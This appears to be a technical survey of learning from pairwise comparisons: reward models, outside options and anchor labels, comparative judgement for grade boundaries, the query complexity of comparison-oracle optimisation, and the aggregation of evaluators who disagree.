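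The pharmacist's verdicts are good training data because they push the model toward caution. But if four other drafts all warned against ibuprofen and differed only in clarity, the best of them would also win all three of its comparisons. The developer therefore can't decide from the wins alone whether to show the top answer, refuse to answer, or discard all four drafts and try again.

Deciding when to stop training is just as hard. If each new version of the model beats the last one 73% of the time, the model might be improving from terrible to bad or from good to excellent.

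We can't answer these questions from the reward model's output either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the absolute value of a Bradley–Terry reward has no intrinsic meaning as a probability, so a reward of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the answer is right. The same problem arises when sorting items into two classes. In *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries*, Cui and Sato (2020) note that comparisons of which item is more likely to be positive can't yield accurate labels unless the dividing line between the classes is known.

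### Adding "neither" to the choice

One repair is to let the evaluator reject every candidate. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add this outside option to each comparison and fix its reward at zero. If the responses have rewards $R_1, \dots, R_J$, the chance that the evaluator picks response $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

The 1 in the denominator is the outside option's term, since $e^0 = 1$. The reward is now the log-odds of choosing the response over rejection, so a positive reward means the response is acceptable and a negative reward means it is unacceptable.

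If two responses have rewards 1 and 0, an evaluator who can reject both picks the better one 58% of the time, the other 21% and neither 21%. If both rewards fall by 3, these figures become 11%, 4% and 84%. An evaluator who had to choose one of the two would pick the better one 73% of the time in both cases.

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. They fine-tuned a small language model to write positive text and gave it the openings of negative reviews to continue. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and a positive score counted as acceptable. To simulate an evaluator, they added random noise to the scores of two continuations and to the outside option's score of zero, then recorded the option with the highest total as the evaluator's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

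They then used the reward model to pick the best of $N$ continuations (best-of-$N$ sampling). Average sentiment improved as $N$ rose from 1 to 32, but false acceptances, where the reward model rated the winner acceptable and the classifier did not, roughly doubled from 104 to 210. When a prompt is hard and nearly every candidate is bad, drawing more candidates gives the reward model more chances to overrate one.

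The researchers addressed this by requiring a higher reward as the number of candidates grew. Their system generated 16 continuations and stopped if the best had a reward above 0.599. Otherwise it generated 16 more and required a reward of 0.748. This cut false acceptances from 210 to 63 but raised wrongful rejections from 74 to 548 out of 2,000 cases. The share of acceptable responses that the system accepted fell from 95.4% to 65.7%.

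With an outside option, the evaluator makes only a small absolute judgement, whether anything on offer is good enough, but must make it every time. The evaluator's personal standard no longer cancels out as it did in Pollitt's comparisons. A lenient evaluator chooses "neither" less often than a strict one, so the zero point depends on who is judging. The film-review experiment couldn't show this because its simulated evaluator always had the same standard.

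Developers must also keep the rejections in their original proportion. If they delete half of the rejections to balance the dataset, Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias implies that every learned reward rises by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so some unacceptable responses are scored as acceptable. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset offered annotators the label "Neither response is valid", but its developers used the label only to filter out those pairs.

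An artificial reference point doesn't necessarily show which answers are acceptable. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) adds a dummy response whose reward the model learns during training. The training objective pushes the preferred answer above the dummy and the other answer below it. This allows the method to use answers that don't come in pairs, but nobody has judged the dummy acceptable. Given two dangerous answers about warfarin, the method would still push the less dangerous one above the dummy.

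### Yes-or-no labels at two thresholds

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from a richer model of preferences, in which people may agree about one response and disagree widely about another. Each response has an average reward $r$ and a spread $s$. As in Thurstone's law with no correlation, the chance that response 1 beats response 2 is

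$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

Adding a constant to every $r$ does not affect the comparisons, and neither does doubling every $r$ and every $s$ together. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point or the scale.

The researchers fix both with anchor labels, which record whether a response exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it exceeds a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances of a yes at each threshold, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on the standard normal curve with those shares of the area below them. Then $r - \tau_1 = s z_1$ and $r - \tau_2 = s z_2$, which gives

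$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 69% of judgements put a response above the low threshold and 31% put it above the high one, its average is 0.5 and its spread is about 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is about 2. One threshold would not be enough to fix the scale, because multiplying every average's distance from it and every spread by the same factor would leave every probability unchanged.

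Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. The datasets mostly lacked labels for single responses, so they generated these with an existing reward model or with DeepSeek language models as judges. They tested how often the trained models preferred the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. After training on the MultiPref dataset, a three-billion-parameter model got 72% to 76% right without anchors and 78% to 82% with them. Training on HelpSteer3 gave 78% to 79% without anchors and 80% to 84% with them. Results were less consistent on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where the plain Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref scored 59.3% and two of the anchored versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%.

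The anchored models also produced better policies when used for training, as judged by a separate reward model. In a test with a smaller model, half the anchor labels were enough to beat nearly all the alternatives. Some of these gains may come simply from access to the labeling models' judgments, which the other methods didn't have.

It is also doubtful whether these labels measure acceptability. The researchers placed the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the scores in each training set, so the same share of responses would have passed the high threshold even if every response had been dangerous. The labels resolve the mathematical ambiguity, but only a person or model with an independent standard can make a threshold mean "safe to release". The method would then need two yes-or-no judgements for each labelled response, which someone other than the people making the comparisons could supply.

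### Comparing with work of a known standard

Exam boards can set a standard without asking examiners for absolute judgements. Each year's exam differs slightly in difficulty, so the mark needed for a grade has to change. An examiner who can't say whether a script deserves a B may still be able to say whether it is better than one that got a B last year.

*Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which Bramley formalised in 2005. Examiners compare about 50 scripts from each year, and a Bradley–Terry model places them all on one scale. Analysts then work out which marks in the two years correspond to the same quality.

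The article proposes a simpler method. Each pair contains one old script and one new script, both already marked, and no script appears twice. The analyst plots the new script's win rate against the difference in marks. If the new script has to be 4 marks ahead to win half the time, the new exam is 4 marks easier, and a grade boundary of 60 becomes 64.

In simulations where the true difference was 4 marks out of 100, this method gave about the same precision with 300 comparisons as approaches that reused scripts did with 1,500. It also avoided a bias in the most common version of Bramley's analysis. When comparisons are unreliable, that version's estimate moves toward the difference between the average marks of the chosen scripts. The simulation followed common practice and selected scripts from the same range of marks in both years, so that difference was zero.

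The new method still takes more work than a traditional meeting to set grade boundaries, which involves about 168 script reviews by the article's estimate. It also assumes that the link between marks and verdicts is the same for every judge.

Whoever set the original boundary made the absolute judgement in this scheme. Later examiners pass it on, along with any mistake in it, and each yearly link adds its own error. If these errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 mark, their total has a standard deviation of 3 marks after nine links. Going back to the original scripts each year would avoid this build-up.

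An AI developer could similarly keep a set of answers that experts had judged barely acceptable, and require new answers to the same prompts to beat them. The experts would have to judge the set only once, but the method would work only for prompts with an approved answer.

### Making a few absolute judgements go further

Comparisons can greatly reduce the number of absolute judgements a task needs. In *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sort items by comparison, split the sorted list into groups, and search for the point where "no" turns into "yes". At each step, they ask for a few labels from one group, take a majority vote, and discard the part of the list that can't contain that point. If each vote halves the remaining list, about ten votes are enough for 1,000 groups.

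The algorithm needs few labels no matter how complicated the rule separating the classes is, but the comparisons must be very accurate. For a final error rate of $\varepsilon$, comparisons can contradict the true classes at a rate of at most order $\varepsilon^2$. Cutting the final error rate tenfold may therefore require cutting the rate of wrong comparisons a hundredfold.

Estimating actual values requires finding more than one boundary. In *Regression with Comparisons*, Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018) rank all the items and score a few of them. They adjust the scores so that none decreases as the rank rises, then give each unscored item the adjusted score of the nearest scored item ranked below it. With ten input features, halving the error using scores alone can take 64 times as many scores. With a perfect ranking, halving the scores' part of the error takes only about three times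 as many, although the ranking has to cover a very large number of items. The researchers also asked Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the prices of Airbnb listings and to compare pairs of listings. For the same amount of workers' time, combining estimates and comparisons gave much better predictions than using estimates alone.

Ratings and comparisons can share one scale from the start. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset for measuring the quality of compressed video, fits a single quality value for each video to viewers' ratings and comparisons together.

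Goldberger and Rudi's *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) considers how to divide a budget between thumbs-up ratings and comparisons when choosing the best few items from a large pool. They recommend using more ratings early, to find out roughly which items are good, and more comparisons later, to separate the leading candidates. Comparisons also make each rating more useful. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat D, a later rating of B changes the estimates for all four.

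Goldberger and Rudi report that they at first made the mistake of treating any reduction in uncertainty as progress. An algorithm that does this will collect too many ratings, because ratings contain information about the average quality of the pool, which comparisons do not, and knowing the average doesn't help to pick the best few. But the average matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether anything in the pool is fit to release, and another thousand comparisons within the pool would not reveal it.

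## How fast training can improve using comparisons alone

To improve a system step by step, training mostly needs to know which of two nearby versions is better, and an evaluator can judge that without grading either one. The speed of improvement then depends on how many comparisons are needed. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) formalized this question in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* by modeling the evaluator as a comparison oracle, which reports only which of two points is better. One of their examples was a person having a hearing aid adjusted, who can say which of two settings is better but can't name the ideal one.

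Optimisation theorists usually minimise a cost $f$, so the better of two points is the one with the lower cost. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oracle:

- An error-free oracle always picks the better point.
- A bounded-error oracle picks the better point with at least some fixed probability $p$ above one half, however close the two points are.
- A smooth oracle, such as Thurstone's model or the Bradley–Terry model, makes more errors as the costs get closer, and tosses a coin when they are equal.

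The difference matters most when two points have similar costs. If their costs differ by 1, a Bradley–Terry evaluator is right 73% of the time, and a majority vote over eleven independent comparisons is right 95% of the time. If they differ by 0.1, the evaluator is right 52.5% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 1,100 comparisons to reach 95%. If they differ by 0.01, it needs about 108,000. A bounded-error evaluator with $p = 0.75$ would be right at least 75% of the time in all three cases.

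### Adjusting two dials

Suppose a hearing aid has two dials, $a$ and $b$, and the error of a setting is $a^2 + b^2$, so the ideal setting is $(0, 0)$. Neither the wearer nor the audiologist knows this formula. The dials start at $(4, 2)$, where the error is 20.

The audiologist picks a random direction, moves the dials by 0.1 in that direction, and asks whether the sound is better or worse. If it is worse, the audiologist reverses the direction. After two such trials from the same setting, the audiologist averages the two signed directions and moves the dials by twice the average. With an error-free wearer, three rounds might go like this:

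| Round | Setting | First trial | Second trial | Average | New setting | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | (0.6, 0.8): worse | (0.8, −0.6): worse | (−0.7, −0.1) | (2.6, 1.8) | 10 |
| 2 | (2.6, 1.8) | (0, 1): worse | (−0.8, 0.6): better | (−0.4, −0.2) | (1.8, 1.4) | 5.2 |
| 3 | (1.8, 1.4) | (1, 0): worse | (−0.6, −0.8): better | (−0.8, −0.4) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 |

Six answers of "better" or "worse" have reduced the loss from 20 to 0.4. The method works because each direction, with its sign set by the answer, points at least partly downhill, and the sideways parts tend to cancel. A simpler version, in *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023), compares two points on opposite sides of the current one and moves after a single answer.

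Random directions become less useful as the number of parameters grows. Suppose each trial picks a random direction of length 1 and uses a comparison to choose its sign. With two parameters, the chosen direction has an average component of 0.64 along the steepest downhill direction. With $d$ parameters, the average is about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, so with 10,000 parameters it is 0.008 and nearly all of each trial's movement is sideways.

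Another difficulty appears in the fourth round, where the step is too large. From $(0.2, 0.6)$, trials in the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both sound worse, so the average is $(-0.5, -0.5)$, the dials move to $(-0.8, -0.4)$, and the loss doubles to 0.8. Ordinary gradient descent moves in proportion to the slope, so its steps shrink automatically as the slope gets smaller. A signed direction has the same length everywhere, so the audiologist has to shrink the steps by some rule or use more comparisons to find out how far to go.

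### How close calls slow the search

Jamieson and colleagues studied costs that are smooth and strongly convex. A convex function is bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where a search could get stuck. A smooth function's slope changes gradually. A strongly convex function curves upward at least as fast as some parabola, so its bottom isn't flat. The two-dial cost is both smooth and strongly convex.

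They assumed that if two points differ in cost by $w$, the chance of a correct comparison is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \mu\,w^{\kappa - 1}$$

or at least $\tfrac12 + \delta_0$ if that is smaller. Here $\mu$ and $\delta_0$ are positive constants, and $\kappa$ controls how quickly the evaluator's reliability fades as the gap closes. With $\kappa = 1$ the expression no longer depends on the gap, which makes the evaluator a bounded-error oracle. Thurstone's model has $\kappa = 2$.

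With $\kappa = 1$, Jamieson and colleagues found a method whose excess cost, meaning the amount by which the final cost exceeds the lowest possible, shrinks exponentially in the square root of $T/d$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons. With $\kappa$ above 1, the excess cost of the best possible method shrinks only as

$$\left(\frac{1}{T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2(\kappa - 1)}}$$

Cutting the excess loss tenfold therefore takes 10 times as many comparisons if $\kappa = 1.5$, 100 times as many if $\kappa = 2$, and 10,000 times as many if $\kappa = 3$.

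The dial example shows where the factor of 100 comes from. At a distance $\delta$ from the ideal setting, the excess loss is $\delta^2$, so the wearer has to detect differences of about that size. A Thurstone evaluator then picks the better setting with a probability that differs from 1/2 by an amount proportional to $\delta^2$. Detecting a bias of size $b$ takes about $1/b^2$ answers, so the wearer must give about $1/\delta^4$. If $\varepsilon = \delta^2$ is the excess loss, that is $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers, so making $\varepsilon$ 10 times smaller takes 100 times as many answers.

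Scores wouldn't remove this slowdown if they were noisy too. Jamieson and colleagues proved that with noisy function values, the equivalent of scores in optimisation, no method's optimisation error can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. Their comparison method matches this rate when $\kappa = 2$, apart from logarithmic factors, though it depends more heavily on the number of dimensions than their lower bound requires. Noisy measurements of the slope would be much more useful, since they allow the error to shrink as $1/T$.

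### Finding the direction without the slope

Many problems are convex but not strongly convex, because the bottom of the bowl is flat in some directions. For these, theorists often measure accuracy by

$$A = \frac{LR^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, $R$ is the distance from the starting point to a minimum, and $\varepsilon$ is the excess cost allowed at the end. The starting point's excess cost can't be more than $LR^2/2$. In the dial example $L = 2$ and $R^2 = 20$, so reaching a cost of 0.4 corresponds to $A = 100$.

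Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021) showed in *Dueling Convex Optimization* that a bounded-error oracle is enough to solve these problems. Their method moves in an estimated downhill direction, ignoring how steep the slope is, and needs on the order of $dA/(p - \tfrac12)^2$ comparisons. The factor $1/(p - \tfrac12)^2$ is 16 for an evaluator who is right 75% of the time and 100 for one who is right 60% of the time. If the function being minimized is also strongly convex, the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

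Chenyi Zhang and Tongyang Li found a more systematic way to get the direction from an error-free oracle, in work now titled *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (2024). At the setting $(2.6, 1.8)$, where the slopes along the two dials are 5.2 and 3.6, it would go roughly like this:

1. Turn each dial up slightly. Both changes make the sound worse, so both slopes are positive.
2. Turn the first dial up and the second down by the same tiny amount. This is worse, so the first slope is the larger one, and the ratio of the second to the first lies between 0 and 1.
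3. Turn the second dial up slightly and the first down by half as much. This is worse, so the ratio is above 0.5. Repeating with three quarters as much is better, so the ratio is below 0.75. Two more comparisons narrow it to between 0.6875 and 0.75.

After seven comparisons, the midpoint of the remaining range gives a direction within about one degree of the true one. Slopes of 52 and 36 would have produced the same answers. Each extra comparison halves the remaining range, so greater accuracy takes few extra comparisons. In a version of this routine by Peter Richtárik and Ammar Mahran, about 18,000 comparisons are enough to find a direction in 1,000 dimensions to within 0.3 degrees.

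Zhang and Li used such directions to walk downhill, which takes about $dA$ comparisons, and in a cutting-plane method, which takes about $d^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a convex problem, every better point lies on the downhill side of the current one, so the cutting-plane method finds the direction at the centre of the remaining region, discards the uphill side, and repeats. In the version that Richtárik and Mahran analyse, each cut removes at least 37% of the region's volume.

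### Matching exact function values

With exact function values, the best possible methods need about $d\sqrt{A}$ evaluations over a wide range of accuracies. They achieve this through acceleration, which uses information from earlier steps to choose later ones. Standard accelerated methods scale their steps by the size of the slope, which can't be determined from error-free comparisons. Zhang and Li left open whether methods that use only comparisons could be accelerated.

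Richtárik and Mahran answered the question in November 2026, in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*. Their method needs about $d\sqrt{A}$ comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors. For a problem with 1,000 dimensions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas give:

| Accuracy $A$ | Walking downhill, $dA$ | Cutting planes, $d^2$ | Accelerated comparisons, $d\sqrt{A}$ |
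|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The method replaces the missing slope with searches. It keeps a memory vector, which is the sum of all the uphill directions found so far, each with length 1. In each round it:

1. estimates the uphill direction at the current point and adds it to the memory;
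2. searches along the opposite direction for the lowest point on that line;
3. searches for the lowest point on a plane through the original starting point, spanned by the line from the start to the point just found and by the memory vector.

All three steps use only comparisons. The line search finds how far to move by trial, whereas an ordinary method would calculate the distance from the slope.

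The proof is easiest to follow when every search is exact. After $k$ rounds, let $\Delta_k$ be the excess loss, $G_k$ the size of the slope and $n_k$ the uphill direction.

- The line search does at least as well as a gradient step of length $G_k/L$, so it lowers the cost by at least $G_k^2/(2L)$.
- After the plane search, the cost has no slope within the plane. The next uphill direction is therefore at right angles to the memory vector. Adding $K$ such directions gives a vector of length only $\sqrt{K}$, by Pythagoras' theorem.
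- For a convex cost, $\Delta_k/G_k$ is at most the component of $n_k$ along the line from the minimum to the starting point. Adding these up over $K$ rounds gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\Delta_k}{G_k} \le R\sqrt{K}$$

So steep slopes mean fast progress, by the first point, and gentle slopes mean that the excess cost is already small, by the third. Combining the two gives

$$\Delta_K \le \frac{2LR^2}{K^2}$$

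The excess loss falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of rounds, so about $\sqrt{2A}$ rounds are enough. Finding a direction takes about $d$ comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the total is about $d\sqrt{A}$ comparisons. Most of the paper is spent proving that the argument still holds when all the directions and searches are approximate, which raises the guaranteed number of rounds to $10\sqrt{A}$.

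No method that uses only comparisons can do much better when $A$ is between 32 and $d^2$. Two exact function values are enough to work out a comparison, so a comparison method needs at least half as many comparisons as the best method needs function values. When $A$ is above $d^2$, the cutting-plane method is close to optimal instead. An automated research system called LongTails produced a comparison method with nearly the same bound at about the same time.

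In this setting, replacing exact values with one-bit answers slows improvement by at most logarithmic factors. This is a strong answer to the worry that comparisons discard too much information.

An actual evaluator couldn't judge differences as small as this method requires, though. For $A = 100$, the plane search has to get within about $5 \times 10^{-23}\,LR^2$ of the lowest value on the plane, and Richtárik and Mahran warn that even ordinary computer arithmetic may be too coarse. The method also needs $L$, $R$ and the target accuracy in advance, and it provides no way to confirm that it has reached the target.

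The result extends to bounded-error oracles if each comparison is repeated and decided by majority vote. For a run with at most 100,000 different comparisons and a 99% target probability of success, the formula requires 129 repetitions of each comparison if the evaluator is right 75% of the time, and 807 if the evaluator is right 60% of the time. The errors must be independent across repetitions, but an editor asked the same question 129 times would mostly repeat the same mistake. The argument also fails for smooth oracles, because the method requires extremely close comparisons, and on those the evaluator's probability of being right has no fixed lower bound above one half.

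### The comparison gradient

Chen and colleagues analysed smooth oracles directly and asked what one can learn about the slope at a single point. Suppose the hearing-aid wearer follows the Bradley–Terry model. At $(4, 2)$, the cost has a slope of 8 for the first dial and 4 for the second. Turning the first dial up by 0.01 raises the cost by about 0.08, so the wearer prefers the old setting 52% of the time. Turning the second dial up by the same amount raises the cost by about 0.04, so that figure is 51%.

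The preference for the old setting therefore grows at a rate of 2 per unit on the first dial and 1 per unit on the second. Chen and colleagues call this vector of rates, $(2, 1)$, the comparison gradient. In general, if the evaluator prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \Phi\big(f(y) - f(x)\big)$$

then the comparison gradient $G(x)$ is the rate of change of this probability as $y$ moves away from $x$. By the chain rule,

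$$G(x) = \Phi'(0)\,\nabla f(x) = \gamma\,\nabla f(x)$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the true gradient, the vector of slopes. The multiplier $\gamma = \Phi'(0)$ measures how sensitive the evaluator is to small differences, and it is the same at every point. In this example it is 1/4, which turns $(8, 4)$ into $(2, 1)$. The value of $\gamma$ can't be determined from comparisons, but a method that follows $G$ still goes in the right direction, because $\gamma f$ and $f$ are lowest at the same point.

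The comparison gradient also varies in length. At $(0.2, 0.6)$, where the fixed-length steps overshot, it would be only $(0.1, 0.3)$. The evaluator's errors provide information about flatness that an error-free evaluator's judgments don't.

To estimate $G$, Chen and colleagues draw a random direction $u$, compare $x$ with $x + hu$ for a small distance $h$, and compute

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{2h}\,C\,u$$

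where $C$ is $+1$ if the evaluator prefers the old point and $-1$ if the evaluator prefers the new one. They then average the results over many directions. This is the dial method with a different weight, except that the share of answers in each direction now carries information as well.

Choosing the trial distance $h$ involves a compromise. On the first dial, the true rate is 2. At a distance of 0.5, the wearer prefers the old setting 98.6% of the time, which gives an estimate of only 0.97 because the probability levels off as it approaches 1. A distance of 0.1 gives 1.92, and a distance of 0.01 is nearly exact. But the smaller the distance, the closer each answer is to a coin toss. Reducing the random error on this dial to 0.1 takes about 2,100 comparisons at a distance of 0.1, and about 250,000 at a distance of 0.01.

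In the general case, the systematic error is proportional to $h$, so getting it down to $\varepsilon$ requires $h$ to be about $\varepsilon$. The average of $T$ comparisons has a variance of at most $d^2/(4h^2T)$. Bringing that down to $\varepsilon^2$ with $h$ about $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^4}$$

comparisons. If the curvature of the cost also changes gradually, the systematic errors from opposite directions largely cancel and the number falls to the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$.

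Chen and colleagues proved that no other method can improve on these orders, even one that knows exactly how the evaluator's error rate depends on the gap. Their proof uses objective functions that slope gently near $x$ but flatten out at a distance of about $\varepsilon$. The slope is only about $\varepsilon$, so no two points differ in value by more than about $\varepsilon^2$. Each answer is therefore correct with probability within about $\varepsilon^2$ of $1/2$, and detecting such a small bias takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ answers. The factor of $d^2$ arises because each answer's information is spread over $d$ coordinates, and the errors in all $d$ coordinates add up.

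### How much noise costs

With an error-free evaluator, about $d\sqrt{A} = 100{,}000$ comparisons are enough to solve a whole convex problem in $d = 1{,}000$ dimensions to an accuracy of $A = 10{,}000$. With a smooth evaluator and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, estimating the comparison gradient at just one point takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^4$, or ten billion, comparisons. Both counts leave out constants, and they use different measures of accuracy. $A$ describes how close the final objective value is to the minimum, while $\varepsilon$ is the error in one gradient estimate.

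The direction routine for error-free oracles is a closer match. In 1,000 dimensions, it finds the direction of the slope to within 0.1 using about 14,000 comparisons. If the comparison gradient has a length of about 1, this is roughly the same task that takes ten billion comparisons with noise. Noise therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed by several hundred thousand, up to constant factors. It also makes further accuracy much harder to reach. Cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many comparisons with a smooth evaluator, but only three or four more per dimension with an error-free one.

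*Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) studies evaluators whose preference for the better of two points grows as some power $p$ of the gap in cost between them, when that gap is small. It measures accuracy by the final cost, so we can compare its results with those for an error-free evaluator on the same measure. With $\varepsilon$ now the excess cost, its method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{4p}$ comparisons for smooth convex problems. For S-shaped curves like the Bradley–Terry one, where $p = 1$, the paper improves this to $d^2/\varepsilon^3$. If we scale the problem so that $A = 1/\varepsilon$ and set $A = 100$, this gives $10^{12}$ comparisons in 1,000 dimensions, against $10^4$ for an error-free evaluator. The larger figure is what one particular method needs, so a better method might reduce the difference.

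Training needs even more comparisons when the evaluator barely notices small differences. With $p = 3$, the general formula gives $1/\varepsilon^{12}$, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy would take a trillion times as many comparisons.

Using comparisons instead of scores accounts for little of this slowness. Chen and colleagues' bounds have the same order as those for estimating a gradient from noisy function values, and so does Jamieson and colleagues' rate for strongly convex functions. A developer would gain more by reducing the noise in comparisons than by switching to noisy scores.

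For a language model with a billion parameters, $d^2$ is $10^{18}$, which looks impractical even before accounting for the required accuracy. Some researchers do use comparison oracles to adjust language models' parameters, but the usual approach is to train with a reward model. The $d^2$ bound doesn't apply to that approach, because it uses knowledge of how the parameters produce the outputs. The reward model still has to learn from the evaluator's answers, though, and these are nearly random when two outputs are about equally good.

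### What the guarantees assume

Convexity is the strongest assumption in these results. The error-free methods depend only on how the cost ranks the points, so they need only a cost that ranks them as some convex cost would. In the dial example, the square root of the distance from the ideal setting isn't convex, but it ranks the settings the same way as the squared distance. An error-free wearer would give the same answers for both costs, and the method would take the same path. A smooth evaluator's error rates would differ between the two costs.

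Training a neural network isn't convex under either description, so it can get stuck where small changes don't help. An editor improving a summary by small edits could get stuck similarly. If the summary opens with the study's methods, moving one sentence at a time might make it read worse at every stage, even though rearranging it completely would improve it.

For smooth nonconvex problems, the usual guarantee is that a method reaches a stationary point, where the slope is close to zero. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* describes one such method, which tries small changes and keeps those that the comparisons favour. With an error-free oracle, Zhang and Li's method takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reduce the slope to $\varepsilon$. With a smooth oracle, Chen and colleagues' method takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^6$ comparisons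 to reduce the comparison gradient to $\varepsilon$.

At that point, an evaluator prefers a new version at a small distance $h$ with a probability of at most about $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon h$, which is 50.1% when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $h = 0.1$. The system may be as good as any of its near neighbours, or the evaluator may be too insensitive to notice the remaining improvements. The comparison gradient is the true gradient multiplied by $\gamma$, so a tiny $\gamma$ makes every slope look flat. Comparisons at that point can't distinguish these two explanations.

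Most of these theorems also assume that the cost stays the same during training. Saha, Koren and Mansour proved in 2021 that their goal, finding a near-optimal point, is impossible if the cost can change over time. Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, obtained guarantees for changing convex costs. They assume that the evaluator's sensitivity $\gamma$ is known, which lets them convert the evaluator's answers into approximate gradients. They measure regret, the total extra cost of all the points compared, relative to the best single choice in hindsight. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows at most as $T^{3/4}$, so the average extra cost per round shrinks at least as fast as $1/T^{1/4}$, and cutting it tenfold can take 10,000 times as many rounds. Stronger assumptions about the shape of the costs reduce that to about 100 times as many. With human evaluators,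 someone would have to measure $\gamma$ separately and check that it stays the same as the evaluators' standards change.

All the answers must also be based on the same cost function, or at least each answer must be based on a single one. When cost functions differ between people or prompts, error-free comparisons may not even reveal which direction lowers the average cost.

The method always lowers whatever function $f$ the evaluator's answers reflect. Suppose the hearing-aid wearer prefers louder settings because speech sounds clearer, but the loudest ones damage hearing over several years. Then $f$ measures how bad the device sounds today but leaves out the damage. The dials converge on a harmful setting, and a faster method reaches it with fewer questions.

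## Judgements that disagree or go in circles

The convergence guarantees assume that every comparison reflects the same underlying quality, but developers pool judgements from many people who want different things. Pooling can hide how much each person stands to gain or lose. It can also produce a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking fits the judgements.

### When two judges disagree

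Suppose a developer makes a chatbot's answers shorter and asks two judges to compare the old and new versions. In one case, judge 1 gains 3 from the change and judge 2 loses 1, so the average gain is 1. In another, judge 1 gains 1 and judge 2 loses 3, so the average loss is 1. In both cases, if neither judge makes mistakes, judge 1 always picks the new version and judge 2 always picks the old one.

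This is the earlier problem of a change that helps half the prompts and hurts the rest, with judges in place of prompts. Chen and colleagues prove that it has no solution. Any method receives the same answers in both worlds, so it labels the change good with the same probability $q$ in each. It is therefore wrong with probability $1-q$ in the first world and $q$ in the second, and one of these must be at least a half. Asking the judges again or keeping track of who gave which answer doesn't help.

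Bradley–Terry errors again make the two worlds distinguishable, because the judge with more at stake answers more consistently. If both judges give the same number of answers, the new version wins 61% of comparisons in the first world (95% of judge 1's and 27% of judge 2's) and 39% in the second, so the majority of answers is right in both.

The majority can still prefer an option that is worse on average when a minority feels very strongly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which 70% of people mildly prefer an option and 30% strongly oppose it. Suppose the supporters gain 1 and the opponents lose 10, for an average loss of 2.3. The supporters pick the option 73% of the time and the opponents almost never do, so it wins 51% of comparisons. If the opponents lost 1,000 instead, it would still win 51%, because they already almost never pick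 it.

Smaller changes avoid this problem. If the same change were a hundredth of the size, the supporters would gain 0.01 and the opponents would lose 0.1. The Bradley–Terry curve is nearly straight over that range, so the option's win rate with each person shifts nearly in proportion to what that person gains or loses. The option wins 49.4% of comparisons, so most comparisons correctly go against it. For the same reason, the comparison gradient points in the best direction for the average judge.

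However, the majority is now very thin. It takes about 30,000 judgements before a gap of 0.6 percentage points amounts to two standard errors. Developers of language models also can't easily keep the differences between outputs small, because people usually compare two whole answers, which can differ greatly even when the same model wrote both.

The result also depends on every judge being equally sensitive to small differences, although Chen and colleagues let the shape of the error curve vary from judge to judge. Suppose a small change gives judge 1 a gain of 1 and judge 2 a loss of 2, and judge 1 is four times as sensitive. Judge 1's answers then shift by 4 units toward the change and judge 2's by only 2 units away from it, so the pooled answers favour a change that does harm on average. Judge 2 may be less sensitive because they are tired or in a hurry, and the comparisons alone aren't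 enough to tell this apart from not caring much.

Fitting one reward model to pooled answers has a related bias. In a simplified setting, Aouad and colleagues prove that it weights each person's preferences by the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that person's chance of picking the first option in a pair. A person who has a 99% chance of picking one particular option in every pair gets about one twenty-fifth of the weight of someone who picks at random.

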